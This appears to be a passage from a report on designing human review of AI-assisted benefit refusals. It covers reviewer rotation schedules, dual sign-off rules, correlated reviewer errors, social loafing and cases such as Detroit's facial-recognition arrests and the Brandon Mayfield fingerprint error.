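The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) has a rule against fatigue for airport staff who screen cabin baggage by X-ray. They should normally look at images for no more than 20 minutes at a time. They must then spend at least ten minutes away from the images, resting or doing another job at the checkpoint.

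Researchers have questioned whether 20 minutes is the right limit. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, Buser and colleagues had screeners do an hour of simulated baggage screening. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes and the other worked without breaks. Performance did not fall in either group. The screeners without breaks reported more distress, although Sterchi (2023), in *Should Security Officers Be Limited to 20 Minutes of X-Ray Image Screening?*, describes the difference as small. The frequency of forbidden items did affect how readily screeners reported one. In a test of the same design, Buser, Sterchi and colleagues (2019) found that screeners became more or less ready to report items near the start of the task. A break after 20 minutes would probably come too late to prevent that change.

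In a field test at an international airport, 22 screeners inspected cabin baggage for up to an hour while 19 others kept to 20 minutes. Those on the longer shift caught as many test items as before when the workload was low or average, but when it was high, they sped up and caught fewer as time went on. Laboratory studies had missed this decline. The researchers suggested considering a limit of 30 or 40 minutes. The exact limit is uncertain with so few screeners, but the result implies that a deployer should shorten sessions when the queue is long, even though managers are most tempted to extend them then.

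The EDPS gives similar advice for AI review. Its checklist recommends rotating people across tasks, setting a maximum workload for each shift, assigning no other duties during review, and allowing "cool-down" periods after high-stakes or distressing decisions. Rotation across tasks therefore means finishing one task before starting the next, so that an adjudicator is not distracted by, for example, answering the telephone while reading refusals.

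The checklist also recommends testing operators from time to time without the system. Every quarter, an office could give each reviewer 20 old files with the recommendation removed. A panel of experienced colleagues would already have agreed the right answers. A reviewer who does well on these files but accepts wrong recommendations on similar ones probably relies too much on the system. One who does badly on both needs training in the subject, and a new rota won't help. Airports also insert images of fake threats into X-rays of real bags, a method that a later section applies to AI review.

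None of these studies involved people checking an AI system's decisions about someone. Abbink's officials played a game, the audit partners examined company accounts, and the screeners looked at images of bags. Screening an image takes seconds, while a benefit file can take 25 minutes and a telephone call. The EDPS checklist cites no experiment for its advice on rotation. A deployer can reasonably borrow the reasoning but has no good grounds for copying the 20-minute limit for screeners or the five-year limit for audit partners.

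### A schedule for 12 reviewers

Suppose the benefits office from the earlier examples has 12 reviewers and gets 300 disputed refusals a month, each of which needs two reviewers. The office divides the local employers among three desks with equal workloads and four reviewers each. When a worker's claim comes in, someone from the desk responsible for the worker's employer makes the calls and reviews the file first.

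Each reviewer stays at a desk for 24 months. Every six months, one reviewer moves from desk A to B, one from B to C and one from C to A. The table numbers the reviewers from 1 to 12.

| Month | Desk A | Desk B | Desk C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 9, 10, 11, 12 |
| 6 | 9, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 6, 7, 8 | 5, 10, 11, 12 |
| 12 | 9, 10, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 7, 8 | 5, 6, 11, 12 |
| 18 | 9, 10, 11, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 8 | 5, 6, 7, 12 |
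| 24 | 9, 10, 11, 12 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 |

Some reviewers serve a shorter first term so that the moves don't all fall on the same day. After that, everyone serves the full two years and returns to a desk only after four years away. Three of the four people at each desk always have at least six months' experience there. The published version of *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, by Gipper and colleagues, gives some support for staggering. It found more disruption when several members of an audit team started with a client together. The two-year term is a judgement, and it is shorter than an audit partner's because a reviewer may speak to the same employer every week.

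The handover takes the six weeks before each move. In the first two weeks, the person going to desk B sits with the person leaving it. The person going to desk C does the same in the next two weeks, and the person going to desk A in the last two. Each newcomer spends two weeks learning instead of closing files, so six moves a year take up 12 working weeks, or about 2% of the team's time, plus the time departing reviewers spend explaining the work.

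Departing reviewers should tell their successors how the employers keep their records and where the system tends to go wrong, but should not say how they would decide the open files. After the move, the successor rereads 20 of the predecessor's recent files, chosen at random. The predecessor should know about this check in advance, since the Chinese audits suggest that people work more carefully when a successor will see the results.

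For the second review, software draws one of the other 11 reviewers at random. Each reviewer takes part in 50 of the 300 double reviews a month and shares an average of four or five with any one colleague. Under fixed pairs, a reviewer would share all 50 with the same partner. In eight of 11 draws on average, the second reviewer comes from another desk and has no current dealings with the employer.

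Random pairing makes it harder for two reviewers to trade favours or collude, but a pair who share four or five files a month still deal with each other repeatedly. The software should therefore hide each reviewer's name from the other until both have decided, as Abbink's experiment did. It should also log every draw, and a manager should be able to request a new draw only for a conflict of interest or an absence.

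The protection weakens quickly as an office gets smaller. Four reviewers can form only six pairs, and each reviewer works with any given colleague on a third of their cases. Two small offices could pool their reviewers for second reviews, provided both groups know the rules that apply.

Within the day, reviewers could alternate an hour of reading recommendations with at least 20 minutes of other work, such as calling claimants whose files they have already read. The hour is a starting point, which the office could test by randomly assigning some weeks to 30-minute sessions and others to 60-minute sessions, then rechecking a sample of files from each. As with accuracy pay, real errors are rare, so test files with known answers would show a difference sooner.

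### When rotation fails

Rotation cannot remove a conflict of interest that all the reviewers share. If all 12 reviewers answer to a manager who must deliver savings, a newcomer has the same reason to refuse claims as the person who left. If Australia's Robodebt managers had moved compliance officers between teams every month, the officers would still have been ranked by the debts they raised. Suppose pressure from above keeps every reviewer's override rate at 2% when 12% would be justified. The 300 disputed refusals will then produce about six overrides instead of 36, whichever reviewers get them. The office has to change the reporting line or the targets before rotation can help.

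Audit research suggests that a new person under the same management is a weak form of independence. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, studied the issues that European auditors highlight in their reports. The findings suggest that a new audit firm can break with old habits, while a new partner in the same firm may have limited influence because the firm standardises its work. Biswas and colleagues found better accounts from the second year after a company changed its audit firm, but no improvement after a change of partner alone. Companies that change audit firms may differ from the rest in other ways, so neither result proves that outsiders do better work.

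A manager who controls the timetable can use rotation as a punishment. Gipper and colleagues found that when a partner left a client early without an obvious reason such as retirement, the client's accounts were more likely to have needed correcting. Some audit firms apparently use early moves to replace weak partners, which is sensible, but a benefits manager could use the same power to remove an adjudicator who overrides too many refusals and call the move routine. The office should publish the dates of all moves in advance and have someone outside the unit approve exceptions. It should also check whether reviewers who leave early had overridden the system more often than those who stayed.

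People can also get round a time limit by leaving and coming back. In China, an audit partner may return to a client after two years away. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* found that the old partner was more likely to return if the client had faced larger corrections just before the two years were up. This may be because companies want their old partner back when the new one is strict. *Audit partner tenure management and audit opinions* (2025) concludes that some partners time their departures to get round the rules, and finds no improvement in audits by their replacements. A benefits office should not let an employer or a vendor ask for a particular reviewer, and should record any request.

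Even when rotation is well run, every reviewer still sees the AI system's recommendation. If a misleading summary persuades reviewer 1 that the warehouse worker quit without a reason, it may also persuade reviewer 9, even if reviewer 9 has just rotated in.

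## Designing dual sign-off

A deployer that adds a second reviewer has to settle which decisions need a second signature, who the second reviewer is, what that person knows, and what happens when the two reviewers disagree. Some combinations of these choices let through more wrongful refusals than a single reviewer would.

The examples in this section use the same illustrative numbers, which a deployer should replace with its own. An AI system recommends 10,000 refusals, of which 500 (5%) are wrong. Each reviewer misses 40% of the wrongful refusals and objects to 5% of the correct ones. A single reviewer therefore lets 200 wrongful refusals through and blocks 475 correct ones.

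### Which decision needs the second signature

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two ways for an organisation to choose projects. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if both evaluators approve it. In what they call a polyarchy, one approval is enough, so a project that one evaluator rejects can still go ahead if the other approves it.

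Suppose each of two evaluators independently approves a certain kind of project with probability *p*. A hierarchy, which requires both approvals, accepts it with probability *p*², which is less than *p*. A polyarchy, which requires only one, accepts it with probability 2*p* − *p*², which is more than *p*. Compared with a single evaluator, a hierarchy therefore accepts fewer bad projects and fewer good ones, while a polyarchy accepts more of both. Which is better depends on how common bad projects are and how serious each kind of mistake is.

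The same reasoning applies to refusals. In the example, a reviewer approves a wrongful refusal with probability 0.4 and a correct one with probability 0.95. The table shows what happens under different rules if reviewers judge independently.

| Rule | Wrongful refusals that go through, out of 500 | Correct refusals blocked, out of 9,500 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 200 | 475 |
| A refusal needs both reviewers | 80 | 926 |
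| An override needs both reviewers | 320 | 24 |
| Two reviewers decide, and a third breaks ties | 176 | 69 |

A deployer that requires a second signature only on overrides is using the third rule. A wrongful refusal then stands if either reviewer accepts it, so the office lets through 120 more wrongful refusals than it did before it added the second reviewer.

The true figure would probably be higher, because objecting now means waiting for a colleague and perhaps losing the argument. If reviewers kept quiet about one in five of the errors they noticed, they would raise 240 objections to wrongful refusals instead of 300. The second reviewer would agree with 144 of them, and 356 wrongful refusals would go through.

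Allegheny County's child-welfare office, Green's one encouraging example, has a rule of this kind. When the algorithm gives a report of suspected abuse or neglect one of the highest scores, the county investigates unless a supervisor approves an override. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a period when a technical fault produced some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The rule evidently did not stop them from overriding, but the study cannot show how many more errors they would have corrected without the rule.

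The county also has a reason for its rule: if staff wrongly dismiss a report, a child may stay in danger, and if they wrongly pursue one, a family faces a needless investigation. Where mistakes in both directions can do serious harm, a deployer could require two signatures for either decision. Benefit decisions are simpler, since most of the harm comes from wrongly refusing a benefit.

Whether a decision needs a second signature should therefore depend on the harm it does, regardless of whether the reviewer agrees with the system. If the system recommends paying the warehouse worker's claim and an adjudicator wants to override it and refuse, two people should have to sign the refusal. This rule would also have applied to the American judges who overrode advice to release defendants before trial.

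### Working blind or in sequence

The EDPS describes two ways to apply the four-eyes principle. In sequential review, one person decides and a second confirms or challenges the decision. In parallel review, two people assess the case without knowing each other's conclusions. The EDPS associates sequential review with accountability and careful reflection, and considers it well suited to administrative decisions when there is enough time. It recommends parallel review for faster work such as air traffic control and medical diagnosis, because neither judgement can bias the other.

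A benefits office can have its two reviewers work independently or not, but having plenty of time is not a good reason to give up their independence. The office pays for the second reviewer mainly to catch what the first one missed. How often that happens depends on how much the two err on the same cases (correlated errors).

Let *m* be the share of wrongful refusals that each reviewer misses, and let *r* be the correlation between their misses. If *r* is 0, one reviewer's miss says nothing about whether the other will miss the same case. If *r* is 1, they miss exactly the same cases. The share that both miss is

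*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*).

The first term is the share of errors both reviewers would miss if they judged independently, and the second is the extra share they both miss because their misses are correlated. With *m* at 0.4 and *r* at 0, both miss 16% of the 500 wrongful refusals, or 80. With *r* at 0.5, they both miss 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 28%, or 140. The second reviewer therefore catches 60% of the errors the first missed when their judgments are independent, but only 30% when the correlation is 0.5.

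Blind second review should lower *r*, since the second reviewer cannot simply adopt the first one's answer. The office has to hide the first signature and also mix in the files that the first reviewer objected to. If it forwarded only approved files, the second reviewer would know the first one's answer just from receiving the file. The example has 775 files with objections, so at 12 minutes a file, blind review takes 155 hours more than sequential review.

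The second reviewer may still need facts that the first one found. Suppose the first adjudicator phones the warehouse worker and learns that her shifts regularly ran with half the usual staff. The second adjudicator should see a note of what she said, but not the first one's opinion of whether it justified quitting. The note can be slanted, so it is safer for the second adjudicator to call the claimant too if the case depends on what the claimant meant.

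Even in a blind review, both people usually see the AI's recommendation. The EDPS notes that some hospitals encourage clinicians in radiology to make an initial judgement before they see the AI's assessment, and says that this can reduce automation bias. An office could similarly have its second reviewer record a decision from the file alone before seeing the recommendation. This takes longer, because the reviewer has to find the relevant facts without the system's summary.

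### Choosing the second person

If reviewers' errors are correlated, the most skilled colleague is not always the best second reviewer. Suppose the first reviewer misses 40% of errors and an office has two candidates for the second. One also misses 40% but learned the work from the first reviewer, and their misses have a correlation of 0.5. The other misses 50% but judges independently. Out of 500 wrongful refusals, 140 would get past both reviewers if the office chose the more skilled candidate, compared with 100 (500 × 0.4 × 0.5) if it chose the independent one.

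A second reviewer with different training or different evidence may therefore be more useful than one who closely matches the first. For a refused unemployment claim, an adjudicator who knows workplace safety rules might notice a problem that a specialist in earnings records would miss. But a reviewer who understands too little of the case will either approve everything or object at random.

The two reviewers should also have roughly equal standing. A junior reviewer may hesitate to contradict a senior one, and a reviewer whose supervisor signs second may try to guess what the supervisor wants, because the supervisor has power over their appraisal. A supervisor's signature can confirm that staff followed the procedure, but an office should not count it as an independent review of the merits. Both reviewers must be free of conflicts of interest, and a random draw, as described in the previous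 section, keeps either from choosing the other.

### When the two disagree

With the numbers above, two independent reviewers disagree on about 1,140 of the 10,000 files, and 240 of those contain wrongful refusals. The procedure for handling these disagreements matters as much as the second signature.

The simplest rule is that a refusal takes effect only if both reviewers approve it. This leaves 80 wrongful refusals but blocks 926 correct ones, so the office pays some people who do not qualify. It can reduce these payments by gathering more evidence before deciding cases where the reviewers disagree.

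If a third reviewer with the same abilities breaks the ties, the office blocks only 69 correct refusals, but it lets through 176 wrongful ones, just 24 fewer than with one reviewer. The third reviewer misses 40% of the 240 disputed errors, which adds 96 to the 80 that both of the others missed. A casting vote therefore improves overall accuracy but removes most of the extra protection for claimants.

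The office can recover much of this protection if the third reviewer investigates instead of only rereading the file. Suppose the reviewer phones both sides, spends 30 minutes on each disputed file and misses only 10% of the errors. About 104 wrongful refusals then go through, and the office still blocks only 69 correct ones. The investigations take about 570 hours.

The worst rule is to let the system's recommendation stand whenever the reviewers disagree. This has the same effect as requiring two signatures to override the system, and it lets 320 wrongful refusals through. A manager who breaks every tie in favour of refusing produces the same result.

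The EDPS checklist advises institutions to escalate disagreements to senior management where necessary. In an office with a savings target, senior managers may have the strongest conflict of interest. The deployer should name a tie-breaker in advance, such as the head of appeals, from outside the unit that gains from refusals.

The checklist would also use escalation for disagreements between a person and a "high-confidence" system. If a reviewer can accept a confident recommendation alone but has to escalate every objection to one, the office has brought back the second signature on overrides in cases where the system's confidence already makes people reluctant to object. A confident recommendation can be wrong, for example when the worker's reason for quitting is missing from the data. An office that wants a third opinion in such cases should let the objection suspend the refusal until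 someone gives that opinion.

### What the second review costs

At 12 minutes a file, a second review of all 10,000 files takes 2,000 hours, roughly one person's working year. The table shows the effect of this second review if both reviewers must approve a refusal, assuming that their mistaken objections to correct refusals are as correlated as their misses.

| Correlation *r* | Wrongful refusals left | Extra errors caught | Hours per extra error caught | Correct refusals blocked |
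|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 120 | 17 | 926 |
| 0.25 | 110 | 90 | 22 | 813 |
| 0.5 | 140 | 60 | 33 | 701 |
| 0.75 | 170 | 30 | 67 | 588 |
| 1 | 200 | 0 | – | 475 |

If a reviewer's time costs $40 an hour, preventing one wrongful refusal costs about $670 when the reviewers are independent and $1,330 when the correlation is 0.5. Either amount may be reasonable if a wrongful refusal costs a claimant months of income.

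Besides taking time, the second signature blocks some correct refusals. In every row where the second reviewer catches anything, the office blocks about 3.8 additional correct refusals for each additional wrongful one. The second signature is therefore worthwhile only if a wrongful refusal does at least about four times as much harm as a blocked correct one. That may well be true when the claimant would lose her home after a wrongful refusal and the state would lose a few weeks' benefit after a blocked correct one. It is less clear for a bank, because blocking a correct refusal can mean lending to someone who cannot repay. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that people who reject an AI system's outputs too often impose costs on the deployer and may also violate the rights of the people concerned.

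Catching each additional error takes more hours as the system improves. If only 1% of the 10,000 refusals were wrong, one reviewer would leave 40 errors and two independent reviewers would leave 16. The same 2,000 hours of second review would catch 24 more errors, at 83 hours each, and the office would block about 20 additional correct refusals for each extra error caught. An office with a system this accurate should choose files for second review selectively, as described earlier.

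### The EU's two-person rule

The AI Act requires dual sign-off only for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on camera with a database. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a deployer may act on an identification only if at least two competent, trained and authorised people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. For example, a football stadium that used cameras to spot banned fans would need two people to confirm a match before turning anyone away. The rule applies from December 2027.

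Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act rightly requires two people to approve acting on a match but only one to reject it. Its scope is narrow, however, because the Act excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as a gate that compares a traveller with their passport photograph.

The two-person rule has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A police force therefore cannot exempt itself without legislation. In these areas, a wrong match can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

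Lawmakers have only partly explained why they singled out biometrics. Johann Laux, writing about the draft law, found no explanation of why biometrics needs two people when other uses need one. Recital 73 of the final EU AI Act, part of its explanatory preamble, refers to the significant consequences of an incorrect match. But a wrongly refused loan or benefit can also have significant consequences, and the Act requires only one reviewer for those decisions.

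Laux suggests that the rule may be meant to guard against bad motives. The recital weakens that protection by allowing both people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. Both may therefore answer to a manager who wants more matches.

Laux argues that if the aim is better judgement, the law should require a third person, because two are almost always too few to gain from pooling their views. The earlier example supports this: one reviewer makes 675 mistakes of both kinds combined, two who must both approve make 1,006, and two with a third to break ties make 245. When two reviewers disagree, there is no majority to overrule the one who is wrong, so requiring both to approve can only make one kind of error rarer and the other more common. The objection is weaker if the law's purpose is only to prevent action on wrong matches, because a veto does that better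 than a majority vote.

The word "separately" could be read as requiring blind review, but neither the article nor the recital explicitly requires it. According to the recital, the rule should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and it could be enough for the system's logs to record each verification automatically. Two operators who click "confirm" one after the other on the same screen would leave such a record. A deployer that wants two real checks has to specify what each person sees before deciding.

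### Detroit's signatures on face matches

Detroit's police have more experience with such a rule. Robert Williams, whom they arrested because of a wrong match, sued the city and settled in 2024. The settlement, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024), contains the department's current rules. An examiner who finds a possible match must "corroborate" it with at least one other examiner and a supervisor, and all three must sign. Before making an arrest or asking for a warrant, the investigator needs written approval from two commanding officers. For four years after the settlement, the city may not propose reducing the number of supervisors who must approve.

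The department also rightly requires the second sign-off only for a match. If an examiner finds no match, the department tells the investigator without a second check. In *Deposition Duces Tecum of Nathan Howell* (2024), which the ACLU published after representing Williams, a Detroit crime analyst testified that analysts also needed no colleague's review to decline to search a poor image.

| | AI Act, Article 14(5) | Detroit's rules since 2024 |
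|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | At least two people before any action on a match | Two examiners and a supervisor for a lead, then two commanding officers for an arrest |
| Blind second review | "Separately", but not expressly blind | Not mentioned |
| Second check if there is no match | No | No |
| Evidence beyond the match | Not required by this rule | Required before an arrest |
| Exceptions | Police, migration, border control and asylum, where the law finds two people disproportionate | None for the signatures |

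The department told Michigan Public, a public radio network, that its policy includes "three independent sign offs" (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024). The rules don't ensure that the sign-offs are independent, because an examiner who has to corroborate a colleague's choice knows what it was, and the supervisor knows that two examiners have already agreed. If three people each missed 40% of wrong matches independently, only 6.4% would get past all three, but 40% would if the second and third merely followed the first.

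The department takes more care with witnesses than with its examiners. An officer who does not know which person is the suspect must show the witness the suspect's photograph and those of at least five other people, one at a time. Nobody may tell the witness that facial recognition was used. The department could use a similar procedure for its examiners, giving the second examiner the crime-scene image and several candidates without revealing which one the first examiner chose.

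At least one wrongful arrest occurred despite multiple sign-offs. According to BridgeDetroit, a local news outlet, the 2019 policy required analysts to verify a match and a supervisor to approve it. In February 2023, police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed. Howell testified two months later that a second analyst reviewed each lead before the supervisor did, so three people had presumably approved the lead to Woodruff.

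A further check also failed. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the police put an old photograph of Woodruff in a line-up and that the carjacking victim picked her. The victim's choice was not independent of the software's match, although it seemed to confirm it. Software that searches for similar faces tends to find innocent people who look like the culprit, and a witness is likely to confuse the culprit with those same people. In Williams's case the second check was weaker still, because the shop employee who picked him out had not been present at the theft and had only seen the surveillance video.

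A federal judge called Woodruff's arrest troubling but dismissed her lawsuit against the officer who had prepared the warrant. The judge found that her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. The officer had not been immediately aware of evidence that would have ruled her out. Examiners could not have learned that she was pregnant by comparing two faces, no matter how many of them looked.

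The 2024 rules address this problem. Only someone who saw the suspect in person may view a line-up, and a supervisor must first confirm that reliable evidence other than the match points to the matched person. An arrest requires evidence beyond the match and the line-up identification, such as DNA, phone records or a timeline of the suspect's movements. This evidence can reveal an error that everyone who looked at the photographs would share.

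Detroit police have since used facial recognition much less. They ran 28 searches in 2024 and nine in 2025, a 91% drop from 2023, and only one of the nine produced a lead. The department attributes the decline to the stricter rules on arrests and line-ups. One lead in a year is too few to show how often the second examiner or the supervisor would stop a wrong match.

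## When a second reviewer adds nothing or does harm

The calculations for dual sign-off in the previous section assume that reviewers work as hard with a colleague as they do alone, form their own opinions and act honestly. Reviewers who share a check may put in less effort, defer to the first opinion or collude. The office can then pay for a second review of 10,000 files and catch no more errors than with a single review, or fewer.

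### Less effort when two people share a check

Social loafing is the drop in effort when people share responsibility for a task. Psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin have studied it in simulated control rooms, where people supervise an automated system that is nearly always right, much as a benefit reviewer supervises an AI.

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016), 36 people, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. They ordered supplies, exchanged coolant and monitored a system that diagnosed the state of the plant's reaction chambers. To check a diagnosis fully, they had to click on two readings while the other tasks continued. The researchers told one group that they alone were responsible for the monitoring, and the other that a partner at the next workstation was monitoring the same system and that only the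 team's result would count.

People who worked alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses, while those with a partner checked 85. Each pair covered an average of 125, counting any diagnosis that either partner had checked, which was not significantly more than one person covered alone. If both partners had checked as much as people did alone, and had overlapped only by chance, they would have covered about 137. Loafing therefore eliminated roughly half of the pairs' potential gain.

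The pairs had a clear lead in the first eight minutes but lost most of it as people working alone began to check more and people with partners slightly less. Both groups reported similar motivation, so a deployer is unlikely to discover loafing by asking reviewers how hard they try. Because the automated system never failed, the experiment measured how often people checked but not how many errors they would have caught.

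*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two experiments in which the automated system failed. People who shared the monitoring and expected to be evaluated only as a team found 25% fewer failures than people who worked alone, and the two partners together did no better than one person.

Adding still more people may not help. Cymek and colleagues describe a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan, which assumes that each additional person makes the individuals in a team about 15% less reliable. Under that assumption, teams of two or three still do better than one person, but larger teams eventually do worse. Although the 15% was not measured, the calculation is a reason to doubt that Detroit's five signatures for an arrest are safer than two.

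Loafing also occurs when people check one after the other, as in most offices. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) describes an experiment by Cymek and Manzey (2022) in which two people inspected the quality of chemical products in turn, and the second could see how well the first had done. When the first person made almost no errors, the second had little reason to look hard, checked less and less often, and missed more of the remaining errors than people who worked alone. Blind second review hides some of the evidence that a colleague is reliable, but reviewers who have shared an office for years will already know.

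### Telling reviewers that their own results will count

The Berlin experiments also tested whether the prospect of individual feedback reduces loafing. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) divided 46 people into three groups. One worked alone, one shared the monitoring, and one shared it but expected the researchers to track each person's performance and report it back afterwards. Expecting feedback reduced the loafing. The people who shared the task without individual feedback checked least and were more likely to miss a surprise failure.

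In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, partners who expected individual feedback each found about as many failures as people working alone, and together they found more than one person did. The second person helped only when both partners expected someone to look at their individual results.

An office can copy this with little effort by telling reviewers that it will measure what each of them misses. But the experiments lasted a single session, and participants only had to expect the feedback. Reviewers who hear the same promise every month but never see results will probably stop believing it. The office also has to choose the right measure. If it scores reviewers on how often they agree with each other, they can most easily score well by guessing what their colleague will say.

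### Brandon Mayfield and the match that three people confirmed

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and asked other countries for help through Interpol. A computer search of the FBI's databases, which held millions of prints, produced a list of 20 candidates. One was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An FBI examiner compared the two prints and concluded that Mayfield had left the one in Madrid. A second examiner verified the match, and a unit chief reviewed it and agreed.

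In April the FBI learned that the Spanish police had compared the prints and found no match. It sent an examiner to Madrid to explain its reasoning, and on 6 May it arrested Mayfield. A court appointed an independent expert, who agreed with the FBI on 19 May. The same day, the Spanish police announced that the print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield had spent two weeks in custody, and the FBI apologised.

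Three people had confirmed the first examiner's mistake. If the four had erred independently, each with a one in ten chance, all four would have been wrong in only one of 10,000 such cases, so their errors must have had a common cause.

*A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (US Department of Justice, Office of the Inspector General, 2006) found that Mayfield's print and the one from Madrid were unusually similar, which misled all four examiners, but that a more rigorous comparison would have prevented the error. Among the major causes it lists are circular reasoning, in which the examiners let Mayfield's clear print influence what they saw in the poorer Madrid print, and their failure to re-examine the Madrid print after the Spanish police disagreed.

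It is less certain how much of this was deference to the first opinion. The FBI asked an international panel of fingerprint experts what had gone wrong, and some of them called the verification "tainted" because the second examiner knew the first one's conclusion. The Inspector General considered the verification's independence as a possible source of error but did not count it among the major causes. Several panellists also blamed overconfidence in the computer search system, but the Inspector General found that this had not contributed.

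The case is therefore strong evidence that four opinions can be worth little more than one, but weaker evidence that deference was the reason. As with Detroit's face searches, a search through millions of prints is likely to turn up a similar print from an innocent person, which can mislead even an examiner who doesn't know what colleagues think.

The court's expert was independent of the FBI, but he knew he was reviewing an FBI identification. A benefits office could make the same mistake by hiring an outside reviewer and sending them the file with the first adjudicator's refusal on top.

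Facts about the suspect may also have discouraged the examiners from reconsidering the match. The FBI learned after making it that Mayfield was a Muslim who had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. According to ABC News' *FBI Problems Led to Wrongful Terror Arrest*, one examiner admitted that the laboratory might have re-examined the match more sceptically if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertisements. A deployer should withhold facts irrelevant to the decision from both reviewers. An adjudicator deciding why the warehouse worker quit does not need to know that she once repaid a benefit debt.

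### Hiding the first conclusion

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011) reports that the FBI Laboratory later introduced blind verification for the cases with the greatest risk of error, such as those resting on a single print. In a standard verification, the second examiner still received the first examiner's notes and knew the conclusion and which finger to look at.

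Another change required examiners, in every case, to finish and document their analysis of the crime-scene print before looking at any print they would compare it with. This directly addresses the circular reasoning and would help even an examiner who worked alone. Adjudicators get similar protection if they record a decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, as suggested earlier.

The laboratory told the Inspector General that it had issued no report with a known fingerprint error since 2004. That is only modest evidence that the changes worked, because errors can go undetected. The FBI learned of its error in the Mayfield case because a foreign police force kept looking for another match.

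Better evidence for independent checks comes from a simulation of railway control. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) had 198 people work in pairs for 32 minutes to spot trains on the wrong route. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. People also did better when they only had to match information than when they had to analyse and combine it. Reviewing a disputed refusal is mostly analysis, so reviewers will probably miss more errors there than when comparing names and dates.

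Even when the first conclusion is hidden from the second reviewer, the two still need a way to handle disagreement. Under the FBI's procedure, the two examiners first tried to reach agreement by discussing the case. If they could not, the unit chief had them document their comparisons ridge by ridge and exchange notes, and a third examiner could join in. The case file recorded the dispute, but the report to the police did not mention it if the examiners had resolved it. Discussion can reveal a mistake, but it also lets the more persuasive person win, and in one experiment the more persuasive person was usually the one who favoured taking a bribe.

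### Two officials who shared a bribe

*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested whether a second official reduces corruption. The 192 participants in Munich played ten rounds as either a firm or an official, always with the same people. The instructions, like Abbink's, did not mention corruption.

In each round, the firm could offer up to 12 units of the experiment's currency, and the experimenter tripled the amount. An official who accepted could do the firm a favour. The favour cost the official four units, gave the firm 16 and took 24 from other participants or from a donation to Doctors Without Borders. An official who kept the money without doing the favour saved the four units and did much less harm, but risked receiving no bribe in the next round.

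Some officials decided alone and others in pairs. Partners first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again, and if they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. The honest option applied if they never agreed, so either partner could veto any corrupt deal.

| Who decided | Corrupt deals that succeeded | Average bribe offered |
|---|---|---|
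| One official | 25% | 3.2 units |
| Two officials, each receiving the full tripled bribe | 47% | 3.6 units |
| Two officials, splitting the tripled bribe | 42% | 4.2 units |

The version in which the two officials split the bribe is more realistic, since a firm does not usually double its bribe when it needs a second signature. Splitting the bribe made officials slightly less corrupt, but firms responded by offering more. If two officials had each independently agreed to a quarter of the deals, only about 6% would have succeeded.

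The veto failed because the honest partner usually gave in. When each partner received the full bribe, the two disagreed at first in 32% of cases, and 73% of those disagreements ended in a corrupt deal. When they split the bribe, they disagreed at first in 39% of cases, and 53% of those disagreements ended in a corrupt deal.

The messages suggest why. Of the 132 statements Schikora identified in them, only about 12% mentioned the harm to others, while more than half argued for a strategy that would bring in more money, usually by rewarding the firm so that it would pay again. When somebody mentioned the harm, an argument for profit followed in more than three quarters of the conversations, and most of those conversations ended in a corrupt deal. Pairs were also better negotiators than single officials. They were more likely to reward large bribes and seemed less willing to reward small ones,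 which taught the firms to pay more.

The extra corruption among pairs seems to have come mostly after the officials learned that they disagreed. Both partners chose the corrupt option from the start in 24% of cases when each received the full bribe, and in 22% when they split it. If those first choices had been final, two officials would have been about as corrupt as one. This is only a rough estimate, because people might have chosen differently if they had known they would get no second chance. It suggests that a benefits office should record both reviewers' first decisions and send any disagreement to a third person, instead of asking the two to settle it.

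The experiment had only 28 pairs of officials, and honest officials could not report their partners. It also kept the same firm and officials together for all ten rounds. Abbink's experiment on rotation showed that this encourages corruption even with one official. The random, anonymous pairing described earlier would make corrupt cooperation harder.

The EDPS cites a 2010 version of Schikora's paper in support of the four-eyes principle, which it says can catch occasional mistakes, reduce the effect of individual biases and strengthen accountability. The experiment is a poor source for that advice because it did not test whether a second person catches honest mistakes, and found that a second official made corruption more common.

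### Experiments in which a second person reduced bribery

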